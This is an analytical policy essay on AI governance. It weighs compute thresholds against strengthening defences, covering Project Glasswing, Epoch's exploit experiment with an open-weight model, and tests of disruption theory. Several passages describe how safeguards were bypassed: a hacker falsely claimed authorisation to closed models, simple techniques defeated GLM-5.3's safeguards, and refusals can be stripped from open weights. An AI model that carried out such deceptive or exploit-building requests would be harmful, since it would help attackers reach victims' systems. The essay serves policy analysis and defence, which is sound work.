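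Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu (2025), in *Why DeepSeek shouldn't have been a surprise*, argue that disruption theory could have predicted a challenger like DeepSeek. They describe disruptive products as low-cost alternatives that aren't the best available but are good enough for many users, and they count DeepSeek among them. They see DeepSeek as one of many Chinese developers that keep costs down with cheaper hardware and open designs, and that often build models for narrower tasks. IMD, a business school, also explained DeepSeek with Christensen's chart of entrants overtaking leaders.

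Silberzahn (2025) explains in *Disruptive innovation* why the leaders would find it hard to respond. Traditional airlines knew exactly how low-cost airlines worked, but their own assets and business model made copying them unattractive. He thinks companies that have bet on heavyweight AI models are in the same position.

DeepSeek is an awkward example of disruption, though. At IESE, Sampsa Samila pointed out that the costs of all language models were falling fast and that what DeepSeek did "wasn't so innovative". If the leaders also cut their costs and prices, an entrant has less room to undercut them. Christensen and his co-authors also define disruption narrowly. They exclude Uber because it went straight for people who already took taxis, and they predict that leaders will fight back hard against a rival that goes for their main customers. DeepSeek's model was not ignored, since it sent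 Nvidia's shares down 17 percent in a day.

Choudhury and colleagues write about firms, and their practical advice is for companies that use AI. These companies can buy from several suppliers, rely on one, or combine outside suppliers with their own developers. Concluding that regulators will overlook dangerous cheap models requires premises that disruption theory doesn't supply.

### From firms to regulators

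The inference requires that cheap models keep improving at dangerous tasks as well as at the tasks customers pay for. This is likely for hacking, since the skills used to find and fix bugs also help a model find bugs to exploit. Improvement is less obvious for biology, where a developer could leave out some of the training data without losing many customers. Cheap models must also improve faster than the bar rises, for the reasons above.

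For misuse to occur, people who intend harm must also be able to get the models. In disruption theory's terms, a criminal banned by a closed provider is like the librarian without a photocopier, because a product exists but he cannot use it. An open-weight model may be less capable, but he might well prefer it because he can run it in private and remove its refusals, much as makers of portable computers preferred small, rugged drives.

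The final premise, that overseers neglect cheap models, is the hardest to support. Seagate ignored the small drive because the large one made more money. A regulator has no profits to protect, so it would need another reason to focus on the frontier.

One possible reason is a shortage of staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and warns that such numbers could strain governments' capacity to enforce their rules. An agency supervising 165 models will have few people left to look for dangerous ones below 10^25 FLOP.

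Another reason for focusing on frontier models is to spare small companies, which Heim and Koessler count among the advantages of a compute threshold. But this also means that regulators hear least from new companies with cheap models. Christensen explained neglect partly by arguing that an organisation's choices depend on whoever supplies its resources, which for a company means its customers. An AI regulator's main resource is information. If most of its risk reports come from frontier developers, it will tend to learn about the risks those developers study.

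Regulators could also retreat upmarket, as leading firms do in disruption theory, by raising the compute threshold above which their rules apply. Heim and Koessler give improving algorithms as a reason to lower such a threshold over time, but they also give a reason to raise it. As training gets cheaper, more small developers cross a fixed threshold, so the rules burden more people and oversight costs more. A regulator who is short of money and under pressure from start-ups will find the second reason more persuasive. Raising the threshold would exempt cheaper models from scrutiny just as they were becoming more capable.

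These pressures are weaker than the profit motive. Seagate stood to lose revenue by putting its engineers on the small drive. A regulator loses nothing comparable by testing a cheap model, and politicians would blame the regulator for an attack it could have foreseen. The European Commission can already designate an individual model below its threshold, though only within the limits described earlier.

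Christensen and his co-authors discuss one field where profit isn't the main motive, American higher education, but it gives the inference little support. New colleges wanted growth and prestige, so they spent heavily to imitate the elite universities. Until online teaching arrived, they moved upmarket without displacing anyone, and the rankings barely changed for decades. We can find out whether regulators neglect cheap models more simply, without disruption theory, by looking at their budgets, their legal powers and the list of models they have tested.

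### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Sara Hooker raised a similar worry from computer science, without using Christensen. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. As smaller models improve, some that need auditing will escape it because they fall below the threshold.

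Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, with under 5 percent of its parameters. Hooker also tracked the best models of up to 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by test score. Their average score rose from about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. She attributes the gains to better data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and methods that improve a model after its main training run.

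This is good evidence that models of a given size can do more each year, as the fixed-bar example requires. It is weaker evidence against compute thresholds, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a larger one. Hooker also notes that no model in use at the time had reached 10^26 FLOP, so she is comparing models that all fell below the American threshold, and the winners didn't beat the frontier. Transformer accepts that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but says the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Compute may be a poor way to rank ordinary models and still a good way to find the best ones.

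Some of Hooker's other objections don't depend on small models outperforming larger ones. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing the next word will fall with more compute, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear, so nobody has a scientific reason to choose a threshold of 10^25 operations over one somewhat higher or lower. A user can also add to a model's abilities after training. Some models can take in whole books along with a question, and Hooker points out that someone could supply sensitive biological data this way without adding to the training total. Harm also often comes from a system of several models and tools, none of which would cross a threshold alone.

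The American threshold for biological models, since revoked, illustrates how such rules can be both too broad and too narrow. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold by a factor of six but wasn't clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Hooker names two models, including Galactica, that could work with such sequences but probably wouldn't have counted as biological.

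Researchers still take the general objection seriously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute is that a given capability takes steadily less compute to reach. It adds that distillation and the reuse of existing models can keep comparably capable models entirely below a compute threshold.

Hooker's proposed remedy is poorly suited to the fixed-bar problem. She would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, auditing perhaps the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models on an index of several risk measures. Regulators would always have some current models to examine, and the index could catch a risky model that took little compute to train. But a relative threshold rises as the field improves, so a model as dangerous as last year's leader could fall below it this year. In the example above, the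 entrant becomes dangerous when it has less than half the leader's performance. If enough better models came out that year, the entrant would fall outside the top 10 percent and would not be audited.

### Risk that doesn't come from capability

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns Hooker's essay into advice for policymakers. It isn't independent support for the essay, because Hooker headed the research arm that published it at the time, and Cohere develops models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them.

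The primer mainly adds that risk depends on much more than capability. A model that searches a historical archive and a similar one that summarises hospital notes can do very different amounts of harm when they make mistakes. Risk also depends on the training data and on how much work the developer puts into safety. Cohere compares measuring risk by compute to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, which is the wrong measure for telling a refrigerator from a dangling live wire. Cohere also warns that a compute threshold gives developers a reason to hold down training compute and improve their models by other means.

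Much of this concerns different harms from the ones that compute thresholds target. Cohere and Hooker both worry about bias, toxic language and misinformation, which Transformer would leave to other rules. Cohere also fears that thresholds will draw safety staff away from these harms towards "hypothetical" risks. But the warning about incentives applies to severe harms as well. If developers respond to a threshold by getting more capability out of each operation, the threshold will speed up the growth of capable models below it.

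### The "Big Compute" paradigm and proliferation

In his Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that current policy depends on assumptions he calls "Big Compute". Under these assumptions, capable models need so much compute that only a few rich companies can build them, and the huge data centres those companies need are hard to hide. Regulators are also assumed to be able to estimate from the planned compute how capable a model will be before anyone trains it. While these assumptions hold, overseeing AI means overseeing a handful of well-known firms.

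Kembery expects a second pattern, "Proliferation", to grow up alongside the first. He describes five developments that would weaken the assumptions:

- **Small models** gain dangerous capabilities with much less compute.
- **Hidden models** escape oversight because they fall below a threshold, because a developer doesn't report them properly, or because they come from another country.
- **Augmented models** gain abilities after training, through better prompts or fine-tuning. Kembery calls such methods "capability keys", since people can share them online and apply them to models that already exist.
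- **Decentralised training** spreads the work over many people's computers, so no single data centre or cloud company sees all of it.
- **Open-weight models** let people start from someone else's expensive training run.

These developments can reinforce one another. A user could download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards on rented chips and then apply a method someone else has posted. Each step needs little compute, so a regulator who monitors large training runs would see at most the model's original training run.

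Kembery also suggests a "slipstream effect", in which progress at the frontier makes cheap models better. Small developers can train on the outputs of leading models, and leading models may help researchers find more efficient algorithms. The worked example leaves this effect out by assuming that the entrant improves at its own rate whatever the leader does. If the slipstream is strong, a faster leader brings the entrant to the bar sooner. Entrants in the disk drive industry, by contrast, mostly used ordinary parts that anyone could buy and didn't need the leaders' products to improve their own.

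In 2024, Kembery's case was already fairly strong for small and open-weight models but weaker for decentralised training, which played no significant role. Akash, the marketplace he describes, offered 85 A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. He acknowledges that small models could reach a ceiling, and that better frontier models might make small ones less attractive to build. He also says that regulators are likely to notice a widely used model even if it falls below a threshold. He presents Proliferation as a supplement to Big Compute and expects compute to remain an important tool for governing the largest models.

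### Whether a filter can be this inexact

Heim and Koessler respond directly to Hooker. They accept some of her points but think she misrepresents the purpose of thresholds. They argue that a first filter doesn't have to track risk exactly, and that most rules for AI shouldn't depend on compute at all. They also expect efficiency gains to gradually weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given risk, which would leave regulators time to adjust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, takes a similar position. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be ready to change both the metric and the cutoff.

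This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since later tests can clear them. It is a much weaker reply to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous ones, because models below the threshold never reach those tests. An inexact first filter is therefore acceptable only if it tends to send too many models for testing rather than too few, and a fixed compute threshold does this less and less as training becomes more efficient.

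How long "gradually" means depends on how fast the required compute falls. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, and that the compute needed for it falls by two-thirds each year. Within months, a developer could build a model with the same capability using less compute than the thresholds in California and New York. After a little over two years, the compute needed would be below the EU's threshold as well.

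## The case for strengthening defences instead of relying on a threshold

People who want to strengthen defences expect dangerous capabilities to spread past any threshold, and they would use the time before that happens to protect whatever those capabilities threaten. In the earlier example, they would put most of their effort into raising the bar that a cheap entrant has to pass.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner rejects the idea that governments must indefinitely stop dangerous AI models from spreading, a policy called nonproliferation by analogy with nuclear weapons. She still accepts most of the usual case for keeping such models away from the public, including that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, and that a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

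Toner's reason is the falling cost of training. A government that wants to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI can watch the few most expensive models. Toner calls this a frontier target. Keeping terrorists from getting help with smallpox is a fixed-capability target, because the capability they need stays the same while the cost of training a model that has it falls. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

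Toner's alternative is to make good use of what she calls the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly forecast what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models that can do it are widely available. It resembles Heim and Pilz's critical period but can start earlier, before any company has built the model. Governments can lengthen it at either end, by forecasting better or by delaying wide release. Toner therefore favours some restrictions, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. She limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

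Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Lennart Heim, who defends compute thresholds, is a co-author, and the paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on models. It traces harm from a model's development to its use, the initial harm and the wider damage, and looks for ways to intervene after the model has spread. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff and let very few of them open sensitive files (defence), or keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy). These measures work the same way whether the criminal's model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

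Strengthening defences also takes time. Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the agencies ask organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They admit none of this advice is new.

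The view that restricting models has failed comes from Uren (2026), not from their statement. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer.

Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that his victims had authorised the work, and together they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate security testing without knowing what the user intends. The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models let misuse through. Uren also claims that the hacker could now do the same with Qwen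 3.6, a model people can run locally, but this is a judgment rather than a test result, so the case is weaker evidence of how far the ability has spread.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld it from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The plan, called Project Glasswing, was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In June the company extended access to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

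The model found flaws quickly. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

The head start ended after about five months, when the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3's developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, also gave selected security partners access first. But Z.ai published the weights within weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), a study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

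The best public record of how much defenders repaired in that time covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and reports its progress on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

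| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In May Anthropic could fairly say that it was too early to judge, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. For the flaws reported by 22 May, that period ended in August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60 percent of them would still have had no known patch in November. At the average pace between May and November, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog.

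The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and some of the reported flaws aren't real. The company now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 such reports by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

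The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much harsher count of 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. The comparison is unfair to Glasswing, because most of the 37,966 are candidate flaws that nobody has reported to a maintainer. The 217 comes from a separate public ledger that seems to lag behind the dashboard. In September, VulnCheck noticed that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The dashboard's total has since risen by 208, so patching is slow but hasn't stalled. VulnCheck also leaves out the repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products.

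Both sides agree that the delay comes from the time people need to review and patch flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, and identifies this review as the bottleneck. In May, several maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Companies that repair their own code move faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a service for business customers. The buffer therefore most helped organisations that already had security staff.

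### Epoch's Firefox experiment

A patch protects people only once they have installed it, and attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public code before it ships the version that contains them. The patch gap is the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users. In the past, few attackers had the skill and time to exploit it.

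*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an offline experiment by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. It tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could write such exploits, and was designed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. The researchers gave the model some simple tools, a version of Firefox and the information that was public on the day that version came out (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. It succeeded if it produced a web page that could take a file from any visitor's computer.

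GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure leaves out the preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more for the first exploit than for later ones. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. They think better instructions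 or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, but they haven't shown it.

Even with these limits, the experiment gives reason to doubt that defenders can finish the repairs during an adaptation buffer. Developers keep writing new code, finding flaws in it and publishing fixes. Once open-weight models can turn those fixes into exploits, each fix gives attackers an opportunity in the few days before the update reaches users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix sits in public code for a full week, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit has at least five days to use it before the update ships, and longer against people who are slow to install it. Scanning software with a frontier model may temporarily add to the problem, since it leads developers to publish more fixes.

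Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. A browser maker can do this fairly easily. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that phone operating systems and router firmware also have patch gaps, and updates to these can take much longer to reach people. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

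Slow patching is a serious objection to this position, but some defences don't depend on patches. A hospital can take an old scanner off the internet today, even if nobody ever repairs its software. The Five Eyes agencies put such steps first on their list and also ask organisations to plan for breaches they fail to prevent.

### Biology, where repair is harder

A frontier model's head start helps defenders less in biology, because the nearest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, which takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. Toner thinks defenders could use a newer model's medical knowledge to develop vaccines against viruses designed with an older one, but only to some extent and in some cases.

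She replies that much of the useful preparation doesn't involve AI. Governments can have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and monitor for outbreaks. Screening probably comes closest to what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, because someone with perfect instructions from an AI model on a laptop still needs physical materials. Most of the other measures also help against natural pandemics, so the money isn't wasted if the AI threat is overstated.

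These defences are slow to build, though, and there may be no time left. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If open-weight models trail the frontier in biology by roughly the few months they do in hacking, that buffer has already ended. She concedes that a buffer may prove too short, or the changes too hard to make, to prevent enormous damage. In that case, even a modest delay in publishing weights could help a lot. A later section compares ways to achieve one.

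### Who gives the warning

An adaptation buffer is useful only if defenders know it has started. With Mythos, they learned this from Anthropic, which also chose who got early access and published most of the numbers on what those recipients achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and objects that the company asks people to trust it without seeing the details. According to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai, which has its own model to sell, argued that smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

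The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that public trends also gave a fair idea of what was coming. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a demanding software engineering test would reach 87 percent in a year. A year later, leading models scored around 80 percent and Mythos scored 93. Such a forecast could justify starting to prepare, but it doesn't show which month a model will first build working exploits.

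Government testers can be more specific. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September, but by then anyone could download the model. By testing open-weight models after release, testers can tell defenders that a buffer has ended. They need access to the leading models before release to announce that one has started, and in 2024 Bernardi and colleagues cited reports that the British institute wasn't getting that access. Strengthening defences therefore depends on early oversight of the frontier, and compute thresholds are one way to decide which developers must give testers early access.

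## How disruption theory has fared in empirical tests

Disruption theory predicts that products which start out cheaper and worse will often improve until they displace the leaders, but it has mostly done poorly as a forecast. Christensen developed it from the disk drive industry, which he wrote was unlike any other in the history of business. Researchers have since tested it on other industries, on his own examples and on new ventures. Its record matters here because testers have time for only some models, and the theory offers a reason to include cheap ones before anyone has measured what they can do.

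### Experts' verdicts on Christensen's 77 examples

When early statistical studies failed to support his theory, Christensen replied that their measures were too blunt and that detailed case histories would show the pattern. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took up that suggestion in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They gathered 77 examples of disruption from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, and questioned at least one expert on each. According to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017), most of the experts were academics, and the others had written books on the industry, analysed it for investors or worked in it. To avoid leading them, the interviewers didn't mention disruption until the end.

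The survey covered four elements of the theory:

| Element | Cases with it | Cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies were steadily improving their products | 53 | 24 |
| The improvements overshot what customers needed | 17 | 60 |
| The leaders were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 | 30 |
| The leaders floundered as a result | 48 | 29 |
| All four | 7 | 70 |

Floundering meant losing a significant share of the market. Where experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh sided with the theory.

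Local butchers are one of the 24 cases without steady improvement. Christensen and Raynor wrote that the meat companies Swift and Armour disrupted local butchers in the 1880s by shipping beef in refrigerated railcars. Two historians of the trade told the interviewers that the butchers hadn't been improving at all, and that their tools had stayed the same for decades.

Overshoot was by far the least supported part of the theory. An expert on surgery wondered whether in that field it would mean "too little risk of death." King and Baatartogtokh had expected to find overshoot at least in computing, but the experts thought it was rare even there. Companies used faster chips to make computers easier for beginners to use, as Apple did with the first Macintosh.

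The law stopped some leaders from responding. US airlines, for example, could not compete on price until 1978. Others lacked the skills or had little control over their costs, and it is hard to see how a national post office could have beaten AOL at email. Where the leaders didn't struggle, old and new businesses often coexisted, as department stores and mail-order catalogues did.

The finding that seven of 77 cases had all four elements of the theory is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Only 17 cases showed overshoot, so no more than 17 could have had all four. To identify overshoot, the survey asked whether products were improving faster than most customers could absorb, and few people think of surgery or schooling that way. There were also only 79 experts for the 77 cases, so many verdicts must rest on one person's opinion. King and Baatartogtokh answer that a few random errors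 wouldn't change the totals much. That is true, but the totals would change if the experts shared a reluctance to call any product too good.

The figures on floundering are more damaging. Christensen claimed that disruptive newcomers displace the leaders "nearly every time", but the experts judged that leaders floundered in 62 percent of the cases, which Christensen and Raynor had chosen as illustrations. The four elements also hardly go together. Seven cases had all four, and four or five would have had them by chance if the elements were unrelated, so the result is weak support for the idea that they form a single process.

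King and Baatartogtokh think other explanations often fit better. Some leading companies, such as Bethlehem Steel, already had crushing pension and health costs. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changed conditions favoured a few very large companies, whether old or new. In at least 30 percent, established companies and newcomers both rushed into a new market, but there were so many more newcomers that one of them usually found the best business model.

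### Disk drives again

Even the disk drive industry fits the theory less neatly than the story of Seagate suggests. An expert on the industry told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate did overlook the 3.5-inch drive, but that Seagate and its rivals responded well to such threats most of the time. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues summarise a 2002 study by King and Christopher Tucci as finding that experience in making and selling drives encouraged drive makers to enter new markets. That fits poorly with a theory in which success with existing customers keeps companies out.

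Christensen also made an incorrect public forecast about the industry. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower called drive makers' neglect of the new 1.8-inch format "eerily familiar" and suggested that newcomers would displace companies that stuck with 2.5-inch drives. Gary Marks disagreed in print. He was a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals, the start-up that had beaten Seagate to the market for 3.5-inch drives. Christensen and Bower replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". By 2015, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more.

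One failed forecast doesn't refute a theory, but this one came from the theory's author and concerned the industry he knew best. Christensen and Raynor made another failed forecast in 2003, when they predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging. The older methods improved so quickly that ultrasound remained a specialist tool, used for example in prenatal care.

The best evidence that leading firms are slow to adopt new technology also comes from disk drives. For his 2013 working paper, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, the economist Mitsuru Igami compiled records of the world's drive makers from an annual industry report. He found that only about half of the established makers ever moved to the next disk size, and those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers.

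Igami wanted to know how much of this gap came from cannibalisation, which happens when a company's new product takes sales from its old one. A newcomer has no old product, so it gains more from the same launch. The gap could also widen or narrow because established companies might find the new drive cheaper or more expensive to develop than newcomers do, and because they have a motive to launch early and keep rivals out.

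Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives. He then inferred the development costs that would explain the companies' decisions, and simulated the industry with each force removed. In the published version, Igami (2017) finds that cannibalisation can explain at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between established companies and newcomers. The established companies held back even though they could develop the new drives more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals.

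This supports Christensen's observation more than his explanation. He described managers who misjudged a threat because their customers didn't want the product. In Igami's model, a company can see the threat clearly and still wait because its old drives are making money. But Igami assumes that companies look ahead rationally, so his model was unlikely to show much of the short-sightedness Christensen described.

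### Technologies that started out worse

Studying only famous disruptions can make disruption look common. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) avoided this by including every technology that companies had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. Their data cover 36 technologies, for an average of about 50 years each.

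The study uses one main measure of performance for each market, such as the light a lamp gives per watt. A new technology makes a "lower attack" if it performs worse on that measure than the best existing technology when it enters the market, and an "upper attack" if it performs better. Technology disruption occurs when the new technology overtakes the leading one on that measure. Firm disruption occurs when a company using the new technology wins a larger market share than the biggest company using the old best-selling technology.

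The classic disruptor in Christensen's theory is an entrant whose technology starts out worse than the established one. Such entrants caused only 8 percent of the technology disruptions and 25 percent of the firm disruptions. Established companies introduced slightly more than half of the technologies that started out worse. In the journal version, Sood and Tellis (2011) conclude that these technologies "rarely disrupt firms", and that a new technology is less likely to cause disruption if it comes from an entrant or starts out worse.

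The 8 and 25 percent are shares of all disruptions, not success rates, and they rest on very few cases. The published percentages imply that entrants made eight lower attacks, two of which displaced the leading company. The other 28 technologies produced about six such firm disruptions. On these raw counts, lower attacks by entrants displaced the leader about as often as the other technologies did. Sood and Tellis get their less favourable result from a statistical model that also adjusts for price, company size and other factors, but eight firm disruptions are very few for a model with six such factors.

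Their one finding in the theory's favour is that a new technology was more likely to cause disruption if it initially cost less than the leader. This finding rests on about four technologies, since nearly 90 percent of the newcomers were more expensive. Only two were both worse and cheaper, as a cheap AI model is. In a later article with the same title, Sood and Tellis (2014) add that quality mattered more than price.

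The study also defines a technology by its scientific principle, so all magnetic storage counts as one technology. It therefore leaves out the contest between 8-inch and 5.25-inch drives, on which Christensen built his theory, and would also leave out a contest between a cheap language model and an expensive one. Sood and Tellis acknowledge that they did not test changes in design or business model, which could also be disruptive.

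They did build a forecasting model, which gives some idea of how predictable disruption is. Using only information available when a technology entered the market, it correctly predicted 63 percent of firm disruptions and correctly ruled out 71 percent of the other cases. If those rates held for 36 technologies, eight of which displaced a leading company, the model would issue about 13 warnings. Only five would be right, though that is still better than guessing.

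### Replies from the theory's defenders

The historian Jill Lepore brought the dispute to a wider public in *The New Yorker* in 2014. By King's account, she argued that disruption had become a kind of secular religion that soothed people's anxiety about financial collapse. Like King and Baatartogtokh a year later, she re-examined Christensen's examples to see whether the leading companies had really failed. They often hadn't, according to "Keep Calm and Manage Disruption", an article by the economist Joshua Gans in *MIT Sloan Management Review*.

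Christensen's answer was partly that people misuse the word "disruptive". In 2015 he, Raynor and Rory McDonald complained that writers apply it to almost any upheaval, and they restated the narrow definition, which excludes Uber. In 2018 Christensen, McDonald and colleagues counted 66,773 general-interest articles that had used the theory's main terms since 1993, but only 133 academic articles on management.

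The 2018 paper also revises the theory. A leading company can survive disruption by setting up a separate unit that is free to pursue the new product. The same innovation can disrupt some companies and help others, as the internet hurt shops but suited catalogue retailers. No innovation is inherently disruptive, because its effect depends largely on which customers a company decides to sell it to.

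Each of these changes is sensible, but each makes the theory harder to disprove. A defender can explain a leader's survival by saying it set up a separate unit, or a cheap product's failure by saying its maker aimed it at the wrong customers. In 2007 Christensen used the theory to predict that the iPhone would fail, and he later said that it was disruptive after all, but to personal computers. Anyone using the theory to make forecasts about cheap AI models has to say beforehand which of them are disruptive and to whom, and the revisions make that harder.

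Gans objects to how King and Baatartogtokh scored the cases. In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, he argues that the theory concerns well-run companies that are improving their products, so the 24 cases without such companies are irrelevant. He would also ignore overshoot, because a company can serve its customers perfectly and still lose to a newcomer. He would then count how many of the remaining 53 cases ended in failure, meaning a blow the company didn't recover from.

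Leaders floundered in 48 of the 77 cases, so the table's totals show only that they floundered in between 24 and 48 of Gans's 53, or 45 to 91 percent. His stricter definition of failure would lower the figure. One of the study's two authors replied in the comments that overshoot can't be a side issue, because Christensen used it to explain why leaders leave an opening at the bottom of the market. That is a fair reading of Christensen, but Gans's version is more useful to someone who wants to apply the theory rather than evaluate it, because it needs fewer conditions.

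Other defenders rejected the exercise altogether. In a published exchange (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, 2016), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere complained that the theory has more than four elements. Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, called the percentage of matching cases "meaningless". He argued that Christensen offered a test for identifying which inferior products are likely to take a leader's customers, not an explanation of every business failure. If so, the theory should be able to predict outcomes that the forecaster doesn't already know.

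### Attempts to predict success in advance

In 2004, Christensen and two co-authors published predictions for six industries. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues report that events matched the predictions in four. Tossing a coin for each industry would do at least that well about a third of the time.

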